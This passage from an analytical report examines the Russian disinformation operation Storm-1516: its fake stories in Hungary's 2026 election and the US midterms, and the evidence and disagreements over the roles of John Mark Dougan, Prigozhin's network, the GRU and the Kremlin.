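In their April 2026 report on Hungary's election, Murray and colleagues found that the operation still used fabricated news outlets but had added new ways to spread its stories. It probably paid influencers, and it used a network of commercial marketing accounts with links to Africa. The researchers identified 11 false stories, several of which got thousands of reposts. One claimed that the opposition leader Péter Magyar had used a humanitarian trip to Ukraine to divert $16.7 million in European aid.

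Defense One quotes the Clemson team's finding that 36 TikTok accounts, with between 10,000 and 80,000 followers each, had posted only promotional material until January 2026 and then switched to politics. These accounts already had an audience, or appeared to, when they switched, whereas Woke Martin had 306 empty followers in 2023.

Other investigators found different parts of the campaign. Paternoster (2026), in *How a Russian propaganda unit is targeting Hungary’s elections*, reports that the Gnida Project, which tracks Russian disinformation, traced two Facebook ads to Storm-1516. The ads falsely claimed that Magyar would bring back conscription, and they ran on the page of a beauty salon that doesn't seem to exist. They reached more than 20,000 people in Hungary, most of them over 50. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank, found six new websites that the operators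 had registered within two weeks. One imitated Euronews and carried a false report that Magyar had insulted Donald Trump. The Gnida Project noticed that the operators now used different fake sites for Hungarian and international readers, which it called "a tactical shift".

Magyar's victory doesn't prove that the stories had no effect, because nobody knows what the vote would have been without them. *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), a report from the European Digital Media Observatory, concluded that the Russian campaigns had limited reach and impact compared with disinformation from people inside Hungary. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, also made the conscription claim in its own campaign, so it would be very hard to isolate the Russian contribution even with good survey data.

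Linvill told Defense One that Armenia, which had an election in June, was the next target. He thought the efforts were clearly worthwhile for Russia because they were cheap and had "very little downside".

### The US midterms

The operation targeted the US again before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. On 20 October, an X account less than two months old posted two videos with a baseless accusation against a Democratic Senate candidate. NPR traced how the videos spread. Fifteen accounts that Linvill identified as bots shared the post immediately. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos themselves, and other accounts began pasting those posts into replies to politicians and journalists. Researchers had seen the three large accounts spread Storm-1516 stories before, and one of them had advertised for paid partnerships.

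The Cartier story took four days to get from YouTube to the big accounts, by way of Burkina Faso and Nigeria. This one took half a day, and NPR mentions no news site along the way. One of the videos had about 857,000 views within 24 hours, according to Alethea, a threat intelligence company. X suspended the original account and one of the large ones by the end of the next day, but most of those views had probably happened by then.

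NPR didn't name the candidate. Austin (2026), in *Russian Group Was Behind AI-Generated Video of Man Falsely Accusing James Talarico*, reported that a Russian video targeted Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, that same week. A second target was Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate in Ohio. According to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), someone added AI-generated audio to a fake Cleveland newscast in which four former staffers supposedly accused Brown of sexual assault. A former Brown intern whose name and picture appeared in the newscast told the Associated Press that the claims were "completely made up".

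The Associated Press story, MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), also reports that Linvill linked both cases to Storm-1516 because accounts that shared the new videos had shared the campaign's earlier ones. This is decent evidence of who distributed the videos, but weaker evidence of who made them. Hany Farid, a Dartmouth professor who studies deepfakes, judged that AI had probably generated the Talarico video and called the Brown one a "fairly low-tech fake". If Storm-1516 made both, it still uses low-tech methods when they are good enough.

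### Views are not beliefs

All these figures measure exposure or activity. A viewer may not have watched to the end, and a repost may come from a bot, a paid influencer or someone who already disliked the target. Keyword searches like those used for the Clemson counts would probably also pick up posts that mocked or debunked a story.

Linvill and Warren write that the stories become part of how users "see and talk about the world" and erode trust in institutions. They document users' discussion of the stories well, but they didn't survey anyone who had seen the videos. The later PNAS Nexus experiment measured agreement with DC Weekly's articles, not with the videos.

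Linvill told NPR that "it is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever," but added that propagandists can reinforce what people already believe. This fits the Cartier story, which spread mainly among users already inclined to think Ukraine corrupt. Lisa Kaplan, who founded Alethea, suggested that stories released just before an election are meant less to change views than to stir up anger or fear and so affect who votes. To test for that effect, researchers would need to compare turnout among people who saw a video and similar people who didn't, but view counts don't provide that comparison group.

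## Who ran the operation, and where do the investigators disagree?

News reports on Storm-1516 often fail to distinguish between who owned the fake news sites, who made the videos, and who paid for or directed the work. There is strong evidence that John Mark Dougan ran websites for the operation. It is less clear who made the videos, and most of what outsiders know about the people giving orders comes from intelligence services and leaked documents.

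### Who owned the websites?

In 2023 Linvill and Warren connected DC Weekly to Dougan through several pieces of evidence, some much stronger than others. In 2021 the site shared an IP address, the number that identifies a server on the internet, with other sites connected to him. One server can host hundreds of unrelated websites, so a shared address doesn't show that two sites had the same owner.

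The researchers also found a Whois record, the registration entry for a web address, in the name of "Mark Dugan". Whoever registers an address can enter any name, so an enemy of Dougan's could have entered his, although someone trying to frame him would presumably have spelled it correctly.

The SSL certificate that DC Weekly shared with Dougan's firm, Falcon Eye Tech, is better evidence. SSL certificates let browsers connect securely to a website using encryption. Whoever requests one normally has to prove control of every address it covers, so the same person or hosting service probably controlled both sites. The author name "Devlin", another of the links, adds little because anyone can reuse a surname.

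None of this rules out that Dougan was only hosting DC Weekly for someone else, and he did host other people's sites. In a May 2025 report on Storm-1516, VIGINUM, the French government's agency for detecting foreign digital interference, found that Dougan had hosted websites for three pro-Russian American influencers. After falling out with one of them, Mike Jones, Dougan said that Jones was behind some of the network's addresses.

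That explanation became harder to believe as investigators linked more sites. Twelve shared a visitor counter, and Recorded Future found a server in Russia. By 25 March 2025, VIGINUM had linked 293 sites through similarities in how the operators registered, configured and ran them. The network had grown out of Dougan's personal sites. One, from April 2017, sold computer equipment, and others promoted his book or attacked people who had investigated him. VIGINUM concluded that he was responsible for registering the addresses and maintaining the infrastructure, but said only that he might also have helped to make the stories.

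Dougan's own answers are hard to reconcile. He has claimed several of the later sites as his own, but in October 2024 he told The Washington Post (reprinted in the Sun Journal) that he was not behind sites such as DC Weekly. He added that if they were "hypothetically" his, he would only be "fighting fire with fire", because the West was lying.

He also told the Post that he had no connection with the Russian government and didn't know Valery Korovin, who heads the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE), a Moscow organisation founded by the far-right ideologue Alexander Dugin. But VIGINUM's report includes a photograph of Dougan and Korovin at the same event, and the agency found that both had attended many other events since 2021. Dougan had also filmed videos at the office that the CGE shares with several of Dugin's projects.

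### Who made and spread the stories?

In *Writers of the Storm*, Warren and colleagues tried to identify who was behind the stories and, especially, the accounts that made them go viral. They concluded that Storm-1516 was tightly connected to the Foundation to Battle Injustice (R-FBI). Yevgeny Prigozhin, who financed the Internet Research Agency and the Wagner mercenary group, created the R-FBI in 2021, supposedly to document human rights abuses in the West. The R-FBI has an offshoot called the BRICS Journalists Association (BJA).

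Warren and colleagues presented three forms of evidence and argued that the match between the two groups was too close to have come about "by accident or simple correlation in aims". Defense One's *How a Kremlin-linked group is trying to sway American votes* (2024) describes overlaps that include invented local news outlets and many of the same accounts spreading both groups' stories. Both groups also hired West African actors to play Black Americans, which is more distinctive than the other two overlaps. Other Russian operations also use invented outlets, so those prove little, and the shared accounts may belong to pro-Russian influencers who repost anything that suits them.

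The report concluded that Storm-1516 and the R-FBI "are part of a common structure", in which the R-FBI and the BJA maintain the distribution network. This claim is mainly about how the stories spread, and it doesn't establish that R-FBI staff wrote the scripts or filmed the videos.

Press accounts of the report blur this distinction. Defense One attributes the report's 52 stories to the R-FBI, while Tuquero (2024), in *Russian influence operations intensified ahead of Election Day*, writes that the Clemson team believed they came from Storm-1516. Tuquero, who corresponded with Linvill for the article, is very probably right, because the count begins in August 2023, when Storm-1516 appeared and the R-FBI was already two years old.

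The best evidence that someone organised the distribution comes from an influencer who took money for it. The American behind the X account AlphaFox told CNN that Simeon Boikov, a pro-Kremlin propagandist, had paid him $100 to post a fake video of Haitians voting illegally. According to Tuquero, Boikov had paid the American about ten times before. Boikov is an Australian of Russian origin who took refuge in the Russian consulate in Sydney in 2022. VIGINUM links him to the R-FBI, and Warren and Linvill found that he was prominent in spreading Storm-1516's stories.

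VIGINUM also found two cases in which Storm-1516 seems to have worked directly with Project Lakhta, the name for Prigozhin's wider influence operation. On 20 October 2023 someone registered a website for a supposed French branch of Ukraine's Azov unit, and VIGINUM attributes the site to Lakhta with high confidence. Ten days later, apparently to draw attention to the site, Storm-1516 released false testimony from an Algerian man who said he had joined Azov. Lakhta accounts then helped spread the testimony. The two operations used the same approach that December with a fake Ukrainian transgender organisation.

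At least 17 of the outlets that carried Storm-1516 stories had previously carried stories from Lakhta, including NetAfrique, the Burkinabe site that ran the Cartier story. This overlap is weaker evidence than the coordinated releases, because an outlet that sells articles can have more than one customer.

In May 2024, Recorded Future had found no evidence of a link between CopyCop and the old Internet Research Agency beyond the sites' amplification of the R-FBI. This doesn't really contradict the Clemson report, which came out five months later and looked at different evidence. Records of Dougan's servers would be unlikely to show who was writing scripts or paying influencers.

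Microsoft took the opposite view. According to VIGINUM, the company assessed in 2024 that Storm-1516 grew out of the Internet Research Agency and was possibly run from Saint Petersburg by the agency's veterans. The woman in the Cartier video lived in Saint Petersburg, but that is weak evidence in a city of more than five million people. VIGINUM could not confirm all of Microsoft's account, though it thought parts of Prigozhin's organisation had gone to work for Storm-1516 after his death.

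The dates don't quite fit that sequence. The first operation on VIGINUM's list, a story about a villa in Egypt, dates from 20 August 2023, three days before Prigozhin died. But his media business had started to break up after his failed mutiny in June, so some of his staff may already have moved. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), a summary of the Bloomberg investigation, likewise says only that the group "is believed to include" former employees of his troll factory.

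NewsGuard gives Dougan a more central role. Its researcher McKenzie Sadeghi told the Post that he clearly understood what would resonate with Western audiences, and she thought this had made the campaign more effective. NewsGuard also pointed to his part in the false abuse claims against Tim Walz in October 2024. Eleven days before the video of a supposed former student appeared, Dougan went on a podcast with an anonymous man who made a similar accusation.

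Linvill linked at least two of the Walz claims to Storm-1516, according to CBS News' *Russian disinformation groups promoting false claims about Gov. Tim Walz, experts say*. He and NewsGuard may well have been describing the same work under different names. The podcast suggests that Dougan helped develop the accusation, but it doesn't show that he made the video.

### Who paid for the work and gave the orders?

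The most detailed evidence comes from more than 150 documents, mostly from March 2021 to August 2024, that a European intelligence service obtained and shared with the Post. According to these documents, an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, began depositing money in Dougan's Moscow bank account in April 2022. The officer, Dougan and Korovin met frequently. In spring 2024, when his sites were having trouble using Western AI systems, Dougan pressed Korovin for money to build a server that could generate its own text, and the GRU helped him get one.

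The documents show more clearly who paid Dougan than who commissioned the stories. In one of the most explicit orders, the officer told foreign journalists in Moscow, including Dougan, to report "within one hour" that Russian troops had killed foreign mercenaries in Ukraine, and promised them bonuses. The journalists published this war propaganda under their own names. After the Cartier story spread, Dougan boasted to Korovin about how many outlets had picked it up. This shows that he was reporting to the CGE, but not who had planned the story.

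Dougan said the documents must be fabricated. Parts of them match what researchers had found, such as his remark in mid-2023 that he was using AI to fill DC Weekly with translated Russian articles critical of NATO. But the Clemson team had published its findings about DC Weekly's AI use long before the Post's story, so a forger could have copied them. The intelligence service also shared the documents to show the extent of Russian interference, and may have withheld others that made the account less clear-cut.

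The officer appears in the documents only under a cover name, Yury Khoroshevsky. Two European security officials, speaking anonymously, told the Post that his real name was Yury Khoroshenky and that he served in Unit 29155, a part of the GRU known for sabotage and assassination attempts.

VIGINUM checked some of this. It found that the programme of a Moscow conference in October 2022, in which Dougan and Korovin also took part, listed a man with almost the same name as the cover name as the CGE's deputy director. It then searched leaked personal data for the officer's real surname with the same first name and patronymic, and found someone whose address was the GRU's headquarters. These findings make it harder to dismiss the documents as an invention. Even so, VIGINUM wrote in May 2025 that it could not confirm that the CGE, Khoroshenky or Unit 29155 was directly involved in running Storm-1516.

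The US government had already sanctioned the CGE and Korovin on 31 December 2024, as announced in the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*. The Treasury said that the CGE had used AI to create disinformation "at the direction of, and with financial support from, the GRU". The money went towards a network of at least 100 websites, an AI server, and the rent of the apartment that housed it. The announcement does not name Dougan, Storm-1516 or CopyCop. It refers to "U.S.-based facilitators", which fits Dougan poorly because he had lived in Russia since 2016.

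The European Union sanctioned Dougan on 15 December 2025. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2572* (2025) is cautious about the facts. It states that Dougan is "publicly accused" of operating CopyCop and supporting Storm-1516, and that reports link him to the GRU and the CGE, "suggesting he receives Russian support and direction". Its legal conclusion is firmer, holding him responsible for implementing, supporting or benefiting from Russian government policies. It also lists three officers of Unit 29155, though for cyberattacks.

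France has become firmer since 2025 in linking Storm-1516 to the Russian government. The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025), released when VIGINUM's report came out, described the operation as created by Russia but only "reportedly linked" to people close to the Russian government. By 2026 VIGINUM had concluded that Unit 29155 directly coordinated the operation, according to the Odessa Journal's summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* also cites VIGINUM as attributing the campaign to the GRU.

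Messages leaked in 2026 also linked the Kremlin to the operation. The Gnida Project's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination* analysed the messages, which came from a server associated with the Social Design Agency, a contractor for the Russian Presidential Administration. In them, Sofiya Zakharova, an official in the Presidential Administration, shared progress reports on two disinformation campaigns. One claimed that Armenia's prime minister owned a mansion in Marseille, and the other accused Zelensky of corruption. The Gnida Project had already attributed both campaigns to Storm-1516 and was certain that the operation's team had written the reports.

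Zakharova sent Storm-1516's results to an unidentified contact codenamed "Edward Bernays". The analysts think he is very likely connected to the GRU, because he and Zakharova also discussed sabotage operations in the West. They conclude that Storm-1516 was at least coordinated with Zakharova, and that the GRU's exact role remains unclear. The direction of the messages is puzzling, because if the GRU ran Storm-1516 and "Bernays" worked with the officers in charge, he should not have needed a Kremlin official to send him its results. Perhaps he worked in another part of the GRU, or wasn't in the GRU at all.

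The table shows how the main judgements differ in content and confidence.

| Source | Judgement | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linvill and Warren, December 2023 | DC Weekly had links to the Russian government | "Likely" |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Storm-1516 grew out of the Internet Research Agency | Assessed; role of its veterans only possible |
| Warren and colleagues, October 2024 | Storm-1516 and the R-FBI share a structure | "We believe" |
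| U.S. Treasury, December 2024 | The GRU directed and funded the CGE | Stated as fact |
| VIGINUM, May 2025 | Dougan maintained CopyCop's infrastructure | Confirmed his role, but not direct involvement by the CGE or Unit 29155 |
| Council of the European Union, December 2025 | Dougan supported Russian government policy | Firm in law, cautious about the facts |
| VIGINUM, 2026, in the Odessa Journal | Unit 29155 coordinates Storm-1516 | Stated as fact |
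| Gnida Project, 2026 | A Kremlin official coordinates with Storm-1516 | "At a minimum" |

### Do the accounts conflict?

Most of these accounts can be true together. People trained in Prigozhin's organisation could have made and distributed the stories while Dougan ran websites for them, with money from the GRU and some supervision from the Kremlin. Sonja van den Ende and George Eliason connect different parts of the operation, since their faces appeared on DC Weekly's staff page and VIGINUM lists them among the influencers with ties to the R-FBI and the BJA. But nobody has published evidence of a single chain of command, and the GRU and the Presidential Administration may have used the same people for different jobs.

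The case for GRU direction is weaker than it looks from the number of bodies that agree, because their findings aren't all independent. The Treasury described the GRU unit behind the CGE as one that "oversees sabotage, political interference operations, and cyberwarfare targeting the West". The Post had used almost the same words for Unit 29155 two months earlier. The similar wording doesn't prove that the Treasury relied on the same documents, since it has access to its own intelligence, but outsiders can't tell how much it added. VIGINUM's 2025 report cites both the Post and the Treasury, and the EU relied on reports by "Western authorities and independent investigative sources".

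The evidence for Dougan's role in the websites is stronger. Clemson, Recorded Future and VIGINUM each examined technical records and reached similar conclusions, and other researchers could check much of that work.

The one clear disagreement about Dougan concerns the period after 2024. The Gnida Project found no clear evidence that he was involved in running the websites from 2025. It observed that the operators had largely switched to disposable sites, each built for a single story, though they still set up large networks for the German and Moldovan elections. In September 2025, Recorded Future was still using what it knew about Dougan to explain how CopyCop worked. VIGINUM also held him responsible for the infrastructure, but its data ended in March 2025.

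The Gnida Project thinks Dougan probably still helps produce the stories, because it recognised his voice in the narration of one campaign. If it is also right that he had stopped working on the websites, the EU sanctioned him partly for work he had given up about a year earlier.
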